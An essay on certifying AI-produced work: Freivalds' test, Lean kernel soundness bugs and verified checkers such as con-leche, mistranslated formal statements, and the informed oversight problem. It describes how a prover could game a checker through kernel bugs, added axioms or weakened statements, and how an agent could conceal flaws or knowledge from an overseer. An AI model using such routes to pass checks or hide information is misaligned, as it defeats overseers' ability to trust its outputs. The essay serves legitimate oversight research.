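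A randomized check needs a lower error rate if the model can keep trying. Suppose a model submits a million wrong matrix products and the verifier runs 20 trials of Freivalds' test on each. In the worst case, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 61 percent. With 40 trials each, that chance falls below one in a million. A formal proof checker makes no random choices, so it has no random error that accumulates over repeated attempts.

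### Which changes matter?

The argument for Freivalds' test uses only A, B, C and x, so it holds however C was found. Developers can retrain the model that produced C, compress it, or replace it with one that tries to deceive, and a wrong product will still pass 20 trials less than once in a million. Similarly, Amit and colleagues used a single verifier for all the models they trained to give proofs. Retraining could reduce the share of proved answers from 96 percent to 10 percent, and users would then get fewer answers, but the ones they got would still be correct.

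Two kinds of change to the prover do matter. The prover might learn the verifier's random choices in advance, as in the matrix example. With a computationally sound proof, it might instead gain far more computing power than the scheme allows for, and could then find a certificate for a false claim.

A certificate may no longer hold after a change to the statement, the axioms or the checker. A statement can change meaning without anyone editing it. If a library changes its definition of "prime", every theorem that uses the word now makes a different claim, and its old proof may fail. Adding axioms leaves old proofs intact, but a proof loses its support if users later reject an axiom it depends on. An AI system could also add the theorem it wants as a new axiom and "prove" it in one line. A system that decides which Lean proofs to accept therefore has to fix the permitted axioms in advance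 and reject any proof that uses the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof.

If someone finds a bug in the checker, as happened with Lean in 2026, users can run their saved proofs through the repaired version. This takes computing power but usually no new mathematics. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code used up all the memory on his own machine. Lean checks proofs by compiling the code, and he could do that only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

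### Is it the right statement?

A proof checker cannot check whether a formal statement means what its user intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes this point and separates honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or try to mislead the reader. It treats all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a statement the user supplies separately. This stops the prover from substituting an easier theorem, but someone still has to make sure the user's statement expresses what the user intended.

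Buzzard, who writes the Lean blog Xena, sets out tests for AI-written Lean code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and whether the code compiles. He illustrates the first test with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and Lean accepts as well-formed. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

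Someone would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, since every n equals n + 0. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The Lean version therefore sets n to 0, which makes r = 1/(n + 1) equal to 1, and proves that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The proof is valid, but the original text was about a number that doesn't exist.

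They also prove that no program can always tell whether a definition of this general kind picks out a number, even with a device that solves the halting problem (deciding whether any given program eventually stops). This rules out an automatic translator that is right about every text. It is less of a problem for someone checking one theorem, who can ask for a separate proof that the number exists and reject the theorem if none is provided.

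In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. By Buzzard's count, 290 of the theorems come with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who checked only that the code compiled would wrongly think it proved the conjecture. Buzzard had no reason to think that the remaining code would fail his tests, but as of mid-November nobody had run those tests systematically.

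Comparing the statements can be a large job. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard knows of nobody who has carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries in the list. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable because leaving a group off the list by mistake would make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. But the proof does not rule out a definition so loose that it made the theorem easier to prove.

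Having other AI systems compare the statements has not solved the problem yet. In May 2026, researchers at Meta announced that AI had translated large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean had accepted about 45,000 declarations, and Bastounis and colleagues point out that AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. According to the project's paper, the AI had formalised 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but a Lean user who went through them could not find one without a fatal error.

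### Does the English argument have to match?

The main complaint of Bastounis and colleagues is that a Lean proof of a theorem need not confirm the argument a paper gives for it. A mathematics paper usually explains in English why its theorem is true, and readers may assume that the Lean proof confirms this explanation. As a counterexample, they gave ChatGPT a bad argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 this equals −1 and the original equals 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid proof, so Lean never checked the argument the user had supplied.

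Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the English and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time. At one point the English paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, because it makes an infinite sum converge in a different way. At another point, both the estimate and the method of proving it differ. The researchers say that the Lean code cannot show that the English proof is right, but they do not say that the proof is wrong.

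The reply is that a checked theorem holds even if its English version is wrong, provided that the formal statement is the intended one. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the Navier–Stokes theorem is correct. The Lean proof uses the weaker estimate, so the theorem does not depend on the stronger one in the paper. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch.

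It matters more to a reader who wants to use the paper's intermediate results, because a mathematician who borrows the four-derivative estimate has no certificate for it. It also matters to people who value proofs for the understanding they give. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean but considers that belief close to an appeal to authority until he has studied the results himself.

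Certifying a conclusion does not certify the reasoning that led to it. A model could reach a true theorem by faulty reasoning and then find a valid formal proof by a separate search. The gate would rightly release the theorem, but an overseer who took the release as evidence of sound reasoning might then trust the model on questions where no proof is available.

### Answers a gate cannot certify, and answers that never come

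Many questions people put to AI systems have no formal specification. Whether a summary is fair, a contract serves a client's interests or a treatment suits a particular patient depends on judgements that nobody has written down exactly. Some questions can be partly formalised. A checker can confirm that a proposed schedule gives each nurse at least 11 hours between shifts, but not that the nurses will find it reasonable. A strict gate would block the answers it cannot check, and a looser one would release them uncertified alongside the proved ones.

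A gate also cannot make a system answer, and even a useful model may succeed only occasionally. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and reported results on 372 of them in its October release. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372, and 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate. The certificates don't help someone interested in one of the other 3,600 or so problems, and the lack of an answer is not evidence that the conjecture is false.

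How often a system produces an answer that passes the check depends on the system, so retraining can change it. Developers have to estimate this rate by testing the model on sample questions, and repeat the test when the model changes or users begin to ask different kinds of questions.

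## Who certifies the proof checker?

A gate that lets out only proved answers is only as reliable as the program that checks the proofs. In Lean, the proof language in which Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, that program is the kernel. During 2026, people working with AI systems found several mistakes in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed them, added a new checker backed by a formal proof, and began revising the rules that all the checkers follow. They therefore had to certify a reasoner and keep the certificate up to date as the reasoner changed.

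### What the kernel does

Most of Lean's code helps people and AI systems write proofs. It searches for missing steps, fills in details and runs small programs that build proofs. None of this code has to be correct, because the kernel, a few thousand lines of C++, checks every step of the complete formal proof this code produces.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying the function to an object gives a proof of B only if the object is a proof of A, so the kernel works out the object's type and compares it with A. This can take some calculation, because the kernel has to recognise statements such as "2 + 2 is even" and "4 is even" as the same. If the kernel skips a comparison, it may accept an object that proves nothing.

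Lean can also export a finished proof to a file for other programs to check. Chris Bailey wrote one such checker, nanoda, in the programming language Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people use several checkers in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, runs checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. By December 2026 it covered 36 checkers.

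For years there was little sign that anyone needed so many checkers. *Lean4Lean*, the paper on Carneiro's checker, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, throughout its release history.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

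On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, traced this to two unrelated mistakes. The kernel did not check the types of certain arguments when it processed complex data types. nanoda did check those arguments, but it failed to verify a name elsewhere.

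On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers fixed it within an hour and published a corrected release the same day. nanoda's mistake had been reported and fixed a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks this timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report. lean4lean shared the kernel's bug because Carneiro had modelled that part on the official code.

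The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* describes another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The reference's August release notes, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, list five soundness bugs, including these two. Two of the five could have misled someone who relied on comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, without also running an external checker. In September the developers blocked three more ways to prove a contradiction, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models.

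All three bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so they mainly endangered people checking proofs from untrusted sources. Some people worried that an AI system might look for such a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner had not seen any agent try this without being told to.

### Do extra checkers help?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues from the Collatz episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel contains too much. In set theory or simple type theory, users start from a few principles and derive complex data types and recursive functions from them. This is laborious, but a mistake in the derivation cannot make the logic inconsistent, because the kernel still checks each step against the original principles. Lean's kernel instead has built-in rules for complex data types, and the July bug was in the code for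 those rules. For people whose main concern is soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

Paulson also objects to storing complete proofs so that other programs can check them. He sees the stored proofs as a burdensome backup that may also fail when needed. They take up a great deal of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He prefers Robin Milner's design from half a century ago, in which the programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so nobody needs to keep the proof.

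de Moura defends independent checking on the ground that the false disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, one of which was out of date. He adds that nanoda caught all the further mistakes that Selsam had found in the official kernel by 1 August. This comes close to the evidence Paulson was missing, although researchers found these mistakes by looking for them, not because nanoda had rejected a theorem that people believed. The September bugs were less favourable. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of the three.

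Another advantage of stored proofs is that a separate program can read them without running any of their author's code. Some people suggested restricting the programs that build Lean proofs so that they could not send malformed input to the kernel. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself, in its own process, which stored proofs make possible. Milner's design keeps the kernel in the same program as the code that builds the proofs, which gives less protection against code that can alter memory.

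How much a second checker adds depends on where the errors come from. If two checkers each independently miss one accidental error in 1,000, only one in a million will get past both. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who can search for weaknesses, because the attacker needs only one bad proof that both checkers accept. Each additional checker makes that search harder, but ruling out success requires proving that at least one checker never accepts a bad proof.

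### Justifying every step

Carneiro had been working towards such a proof for lean4lean for several years, but in July 2026 it did not yet cover the data types involved in the Collatz bug. Breitner looked for a quicker way, and on 30 July he asked Anthropic's Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step as it ran.

The modified checker translated every Lean expression into a set. When it simplified one expression to another, it had to prove, in a small system of set theory, that the two sets were equal. When it decided that an object had a certain type, it had to prove that the object's set was a member of the type's set. This would have produced an answer certificate for each Lean proof, but users would have learned little about the checker as a whole. Mistakes in the checker's main code would not have mattered, because a wrong step would have had no valid justification.

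After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, but it was too slow for practical use because it had to carry around large statements about sets and repeat work. Suppose a proof applies the function "add 1" to the number 3. An ordinary checker replaces this with 3 + 1, relying on the typing rules to ensure that the function and its input fit together. The modified checker had only the fact that the whole expression belonged to some set. Before it could justify the replacement, it had to work out again that "add 1" was a function and that 3 was a permitted input. Breitner's term for work that only the justification requires is "certification tax".

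Breitner abandoned the design but kept a by-product, a tool that constructs any of Lean's data types from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves correctly. Paulson wants this sort of derivation in place of built-in rules. In September the tool also caught two false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built using one of the kernel bugs.

### A checker that comes with a proof

Breitner's next checker, con-leche, has a procedure certificate. Claude wrote the program in Lean and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that "consistent" means every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type is a set and its objects are members of that set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, and a proof of it would have to be a member of that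 set, so con-leche can never accept one.

The set theory has to be stronger than ZFC because Lean has an endless series of universes, which are types whose members are themselves types, and the model needs a very large set for each. Inaccessible cardinals provide these sets. They are infinite sizes too large for ZFC's methods of building sets to reach from below, and if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that any exist. *Lean4Lean* describes earlier work in which Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add, for every whole number n, the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals.

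Two theories can prove different theorems even if each is consistent exactly when the other is. Bresolin and Mamino therefore compared what Lean's logic and set theory prove. They showed that Lean's logic proves a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals does. For these statements, someone who accepts this set theory has no further reason to doubt Lean's logic, though a program that implements the logic may still have bugs.

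The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so relying on con-leche still means relying on the program people had stopped trusting, but for much less. Users need the kernel to have been right about one published proof, which other checkers can examine too, whereas before they needed it to be right about every proof they gave it, including invalid ones designed to be accepted. The proof also assumes that the set theory is consistent, because Gödel's theorem prevents Lean from proving its own full logic consistent without further assumptions.

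The certificate adds no work when con-leche runs, because Claude and Breitner did the justification in advance. On Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines, con-leche executes 31 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel. It checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

However, the proof is about con-leche's source code, and a computer runs a compiled version that relies on Lean's runtime. An error in the compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept a bad proof. One of the September bugs was in the runtime, where a counter could overflow, and this led the official kernel to accept a contradiction. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved, with a tool called Aeneas, that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, uses a different compiler and runtime, so an error in Lean's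 runtime that made con-leche accept a bad proof would be very unlikely to make con-ron accept it too. Both checkers now come with Lean, along with nanoda and lean4lean, and users can run all of them with a single command.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The new checkers were soon used on an important proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland published the results of the first day's checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). nanoda accepted the proof after about 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche accepted it after 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

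The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean release declined the proof because it used a kind of data type they did not support, not because they found a mistake. A newer build of con-leche did support it. Con-leche's certificate covers soundness but not completeness, so it doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the exported proof. The communities also checked for a mistranslated statement, one of the tests that Xena recommends. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

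A proof system's consistency alone guarantees that its theorems are true when they say that every whole number passes some test a program can carry out. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this kind.

### When the logic changes

Arthur Adjedj is leading a revision of Lean's kernel and its rules, partly to make checkers easier to write. Each time the rules change, Breitner makes the same change in con-leche and patches its proof to keep the revision from introducing new errors.

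How hard it is to certify a patched checker again depends on the change. In September, the kernel began rejecting certain malformed data types that it had sometimes accepted. A checker that accepts only some of what an earlier sound version accepted is still sound. Its formal proof may need editing because the code has changed, but the main argument still works. Supporting a new kind of data type, as the Riemann proof required, is more like adding an axiom to arithmetic. Somebody has to show that the new rule also holds in the set-theoretic model.

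Breitner's abandoned design would have been easier to modify. Its justifications came with each checked proof, so developers could have rewritten the main code without repairing any proof about it. If they had added a faulty rule, the checker would have failed to justify the steps that used it. However, this design would have added work to every proof check, whereas con-leche adds work only when its developers change the program.

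Proof repair means updating a proof after the program or definitions it refers to have changed. Suppose a program that handles three kinds of request gains a fourth. A proof that every request is safe probably considers the three kinds in turn, so the checker will now report a missing case. The repairer proves that case, reruns the checker and fixes any later proofs that fail. Users don't have to trust the repairer, but they do have to make sure that the theorem hasn't been weakened to make the repair easier.

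seL4, the verified operating-system core, shows how much proof there can be to maintain. Adam Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites a retrospective on the project, which found that the engineers had spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C code. These figures measure the cost of building the proof, not of maintaining it, but they explain why a small change to the code can require a lot of repair. seL4's developers use the term "proof engineering" for organising proofs so that less of this work is needed after each change.

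AI may make such planning less important. Langley points out that once the statement is correct, all that matters in principle is that a proof exists. If a model can easily write a new proof, nobody needs to preserve the old one. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an early example, in which Ilya Sergey verified part of Move, a language for smart contracts. The proof was 39,000 lines long, and Claude handled the proof repair and the routine cases. The project took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls took two days. No one did the same work without AI, so it is uncertain how much time AI saved.

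### When users upgrade

Changes to Lean also affect people who only want to keep their existing proofs. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, reports on 26 Lean files that support claims on the site. Six kernels accepted all 26, but the newest release of Lean could not compile two of them. This can happen because a Lean source file is usually a set of instructions for building a proof. If a new release changes how Lean searches for a missing step, the old instructions may fail, even though the proof they used to produce is still valid.

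Eight theorems in the other files now depended on an additional axiom, the axiom of choice, although nobody had edited them. One step relied on a fact from Lean's library, and with the new release Lean used a different proof of that fact, which required choice. The theorems still meant the same thing, but a user who does not permit that axiom would now have to reject them.

Keeping the exported proof avoids these problems as long as later checkers can still read it, which isn't guaranteed. The version of lean4lean that came with the latest Lean could not read the older core library behind the Riemann proof, so Sutherland had to use a build made for the older release.

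File size is becoming another obstacle. Alpöge's exported proof is about 62 gigabytes, and con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it. De Moura reports that one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. At the same ratio of export size to lines, a billion lines would produce an export of about 3.6 terabytes. Rechecking all of it after every small edit would be impractical.

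Incremental checking would avoid most of this work. The checker would record which earlier results each theorem depends on. After someone changed a definition, it would recheck only the theorems that use the definition, directly or through other theorems. Lean's external checkers cannot yet do this, and de Moura lists it among the features his team is working on. Incremental checking would help much less after someone found a soundness bug in the checker, because any result the faulty version had accepted might be wrong.

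## Why can a smarter overseer miss what a weaker system knows?

Most work that people want from AI systems comes without a formal proof, so an overseer has to judge it another way. A company might train a small model to write original stories and have a larger model score them. Even if the larger model is better at every kind of writing and reasoning, it may give a high score to a story whose plot the small model took from an obscure novel. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used plagiarism as an example of this difficulty in 2016. Informed oversight is the problem of giving an overseer all the relevant knowledge that the overseen system used to choose its output.

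### What the score has to achieve

*Informed oversight*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes the problem using two agents. A weak agent A produces an output y, and a strong agent B gives it a reward, B(y). The output's true value, by the standard B cares about, is U(y). B wants A to make U(y) as high as it can, but training only pushes A towards a higher B(y). Oversight is adequate if an agent seeking the highest reward also chooses the output it expects to be most valuable.

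For this it is enough that B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an estimate efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its error. Efficient estimates can still be wrong. Even a superintelligent AI might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if we could tell in advance that its estimate would be 10 percent too high, it could use our reasoning to correct the estimate.

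Let Eᴬ stand for what A expects, given everything A has worked out. The condition is then

Eᴬ[B(y)] = Eᴬ[U(y)] for every output y that A could choose.

When this holds, the output with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected value. The condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because if B overrated every output by the same amount, A's choice wouldn't change. But it requires more than accuracy on average. Even if B's errors over a thousand stories are half the size of A's, A can predict that B will overrate a particular story if A knows it is copied and B does not.

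### Two outputs that B cannot judge

Arbital's first example is a partly completed Sudoku. In a four-by-four version, every row, column and two-by-two box must contain the digits 1 to 4. Suppose the top row begins 1, 2, 3 and there is a 4 further down the last column. No digit repeats in any row, column or box, but the grid has no solution because the empty corner needs a 4 and its column already has one. This conflict is obvious on such a small grid, but finding one on a very large grid may take a long search.

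Now A solves a large puzzle that has many solutions and hands over part of its solution. B should reward partial grids that belong to some full solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but its solution will probably differ from A's, and a difference wouldn't show that A's is wrong. If B has learned that 30 percent of such grids lead to a solution, it might score each one 0.3. A has the full grid, so it knows that the true value is 1 and the score is too low. If A had instead filled in the cells carelessly and noticed a conflict, it would know that 0.3 was too high. Since both grids earn the same reward, A has no incentive to solve the puzzle.

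The second example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The widely used function SHA-256, called O here, turns any input into a string of 256 zeros and ones. Suppose A must give B a string y equal to O(111x), where x can be any string of 80 zeros and ones. A picks an x, puts 111 in front of it and computes y, which a phone can do. B could check y by trying every x, but there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ of them, so even a supercomputer trying a trillion per second would take about 38,000 years.

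### When only badness has a short proof

In both examples, A can solve B's problem by revealing the full Sudoku grid or the string x, either of which B can check quickly. These are answer certificates, and B can refuse to reward outputs without them.

In Arbital's variation on the second example, B instead wants a string that is not O(111x) for any x of the stated length. A can almost certainly succeed by picking 256 digits at random, since only about one string in 10⁵³ is forbidden. But A has no short proof that none of the 10²⁴ values of x produces its string. If the string is forbidden, the x that produces it is a short proof of that, but an agent that wants a reward has no reason to supply it.

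Many practical requests resemble this version. One matching page proves that a story is plagiarised, but proving it original would require checking every book its author could have read. Showing that a program has no security holes is difficult for the same reason. A commenter on the Arbital entry adds that realistic cases usually have many arguments on both sides, and asks how an overseer can get the agent to reveal the arguments against.

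For random strings, B could insist that A generate the digits by a provably random method. Arbital notes that this doesn't seem to help with very different problems, such as writing a good story, which nobody can do by drawing letters at random. William Saunders suggests a more general remedy in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. B needs a method that occasionally detects a forbidden output, and B sets a larger penalty the rarer detection is. If a forbidden output earns 1 when it escapes detection and B detects one in 1,000, a penalty of 1,000 makes the expected reward −0.001.

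The arithmetic works for any chance of detection above zero, but training may fail if that chance is tiny. If B checks one random x for each forbidden string, it will catch about one string in 10²⁴. An agent that learns from experience would almost certainly never receive the penalty, so its behaviour wouldn't change.

### How far does greater ability help?

Christiano's 2016 analysis compared ideal reasoners with realistic ones. An ideal Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to every possibility, updates correctly on evidence and sees all the consequences at once. If two ideal reasoners, A and B, start from the same probabilities, B knows everything A knows as long as B has seen everything A has seen.

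For example, A might estimate that a bridge design has a 60 percent chance of being safe. B has the same information plus a test result that A has not seen. A expects B's estimate to be 90 percent if the test went well and 30 percent if it went badly, and considers the two results equally likely. A therefore expects B's estimate to average 60 percent, the same as its own. If the average were anything else, A would already have a reason to change its estimate. A therefore cannot predict the direction of B's error, and B's score is efficient.

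Real reasoners have limited computing power and miss many consequences of what they know. Both A and B know how SHA-256 works, so in principle both have enough information to decide whether y equals O(111x), but only A has done the relevant calculation. B may be the better judge when both see an output for the first time. However, once A searches for its own arguments about a particular output, it may find one that B's longer search misses, and B can lose its advantage.

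Christiano still thought it plausible that a powerful overseer could oversee a weak agent in practice. A senior engineer who reviews a trainee's design will usually think of whatever the trainee thought of, and few designs resemble the output of a one-way function. This is a reasonable expectation about typical cases, but B has no general test for recognising the exceptions, so the expectation can't serve as a certificate.

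### Showing the overseer how the agent decided

B could also look at A's calculations along with its output. In the one-way function example, the record of A's work contains x, so B can read it there. In the reversed version, B can tell from the record whether A generated its string at random. But according to Arbital, B has to understand how A works inside, which is difficult. A neural network's record is a huge set of numbers. A language model's written reasoning is easier to read but may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

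Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes informed oversight among its approaches to misalignment. If overseers knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output, and never wrongly endorsed one, that would be enough to rule out misalignment. For instance, if an overseer asked for a plan's main side effects and the system decided to conceal one, that decision would appear in its internal processing. Informed oversight would not prevent harm that the system did not foresee, and Google DeepMind does not know whether the approach will work in practice.

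Another option is to reward A for explaining itself. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers Christiano's idea of adding a bonus for informative explanations to the overseer's score. The bonus and the score conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the score. Say a flawed plan scores 0.9 if B misses the flaw and 0.4 if A explains it. With a bonus of 0.3, A earns 0.7 for explaining and 0.9 for keeping quiet. Raising the bonus to 0.6 makes the explained plan worth 1.0. But a sound plan with little to explain might score 0.9 and earn a bonus of only 0.05, for a total of 0.95, so A does best by choosing the flawed plan and explaining the flaw. The comment on Arbital's entry warns of this effect, in which the agent picks actions because there is a lot to say about them.

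In OpenAI's 2025 work on "confessions", summarised in *Split Personality Training* (2026), a model answers and then reports separately on its own conduct. The reward for an honest report is independent of the reward for the task, so admitting a flaw does not reduce the task reward. The method missed little of the models' misbehaviour. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that are inactive while the main model works, so training the reporter cannot change the main model. During training, both methods still need a way to tell which reports are honest. If B cannot tell, a confession that leaves something out may receive as much reward as a full one.

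### What would it take to know everything A knows?

*Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) proposes a definition of when an overseer is better informed than the system it checks. Requiring the overseer to be more accurate about every quantity would be too strict, because true information can make some estimates worse. Suppose a die has landed on 5. Someone who learns only that the number is greater than 3 will raise their probability of a 6 from 1/6 to 1/3, which makes that estimate less accurate.

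Christiano instead asks whether an observer who heard both B's estimates and A's would always go by B's. B epistemically dominates A, from this observer's point of view, if

E[X | Φ(Eᴮ, Eᴬ)] = E[Eᴮ[X] | Φ(Eᴮ, Eᴬ)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable property Φ. X could be 1 if a bridge will stand and 0 if it will fall. Eᴬ[X] and Eᴮ[X] are A's and B's estimates of X, and E with no superscript is the observer's expectation. The vertical bar means "given". Φ is something the observer might learn about the two sets of estimates, such as "B's estimate for the bridge is about 0.8 and A's is about 0.3". It has to be simple to define, and, roughly speaking, a finite number of approximate estimates must be enough to confirm it. The left side is what the observer then expects X to be, and the right side is what the observer then expects B's estimate to be.

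After learning these two estimates, the observer must therefore expect about 0.8. If the observer would settle on 0.6 because A's estimate may reflect something that B's misses, B does not dominate A. B also fails to dominate A in the one-way function example. B might put the chance that y has the required form near zero, while A, which has x, puts it at 1. An observer who knew how A had chosen y would accept A's estimate.

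An overseer B that dominates A solves the informed oversight problem from the observer's point of view. If B scores each output by its own estimate of the output's value, the observer expects higher-scoring outputs to be better, whatever A's estimates are. An agent that picks the highest-scoring output therefore picks the one the observer would want.

The formula refers to A's beliefs, which A's answers may not reveal. Christiano takes B's beliefs to be whatever B answers when asked, but he allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to A. For example, if a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves what it believes about the position. A program that outputs "prime" for 97, and would have output "composite" if 97 had been composite, in some sense knows that 97 is prime.

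No single overseer could dominate every possible system, so Christiano considers a family of them. Each system C is checked by an overseer B[C], whose resources depend on C's complexity and which is ideally only slightly more powerful than C. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, B[C] dominates the beliefs any reasonable method would ascribe to C. In a practical version, B[C] could also inspect C, for example by sharing a neural network's weights during training. Christiano hoped amplification or debate could produce such overseers, but he thought none of his suggestions would plausibly be universal without additional mechanisms.

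### Whose point of view, and which beliefs?

The definition depends on the observer. If the observer knows some fact, B has to know it too, or the observer will not always defer to B. One commenter's example is a random number the observer has just thought of. The developers of an AI system may conclude that their overseer dominates it, while users with different beliefs do not.

Christiano replies that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, and an overseer that dominates the system removes that expectation, although it doesn't guarantee safety. He would prefer a definition based on justified belief, but philosophers have long worked on that problem without making enough progress for his purposes. His reply seems adequate for developers deciding whether to trust their own overseer. It is less useful for certifying the overseer to outsiders, because it works only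 for people who share enough of the developers' beliefs.

Another commenter objected that nobody can infer a system's beliefs from its outputs without first assuming how rational it is, so the interpreter in effect decides what the system believes. Christiano answered that he doesn't need one correct interpretation, because B has to dominate the beliefs that every reasonable interpretation assigns to the system. Fanciful interpretations make this no harder, because a system is hard to dominate due to the work it does to make its beliefs accurate. For example, someone could say that a calculator has beliefs about what pleases God, but no observer would trust those beliefs over B's.

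The word "reasonable" still has to exclude some interpretations. A program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know Fermat's Last Theorem, although it gives the right answer when someone asks whether the theorem is true. Christiano's guideline is that the hard part of working out the answer must not happen in the interpretation itself. He has no precise rule and calls this the most informal part of the definition.

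A further objection appears in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, which discusses HCH, an idealised overseer in which a person consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, and so on. Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 mathematical results, many of which came to him in flashes of insight. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. But checking a result step by step does not reproduce the intuition that suggested it, and B would need whatever that intuition contained. A commenter adds that working out how such a reasoner functions could take far more computation than running it, in which case B[C] would have to be much more powerful than C.

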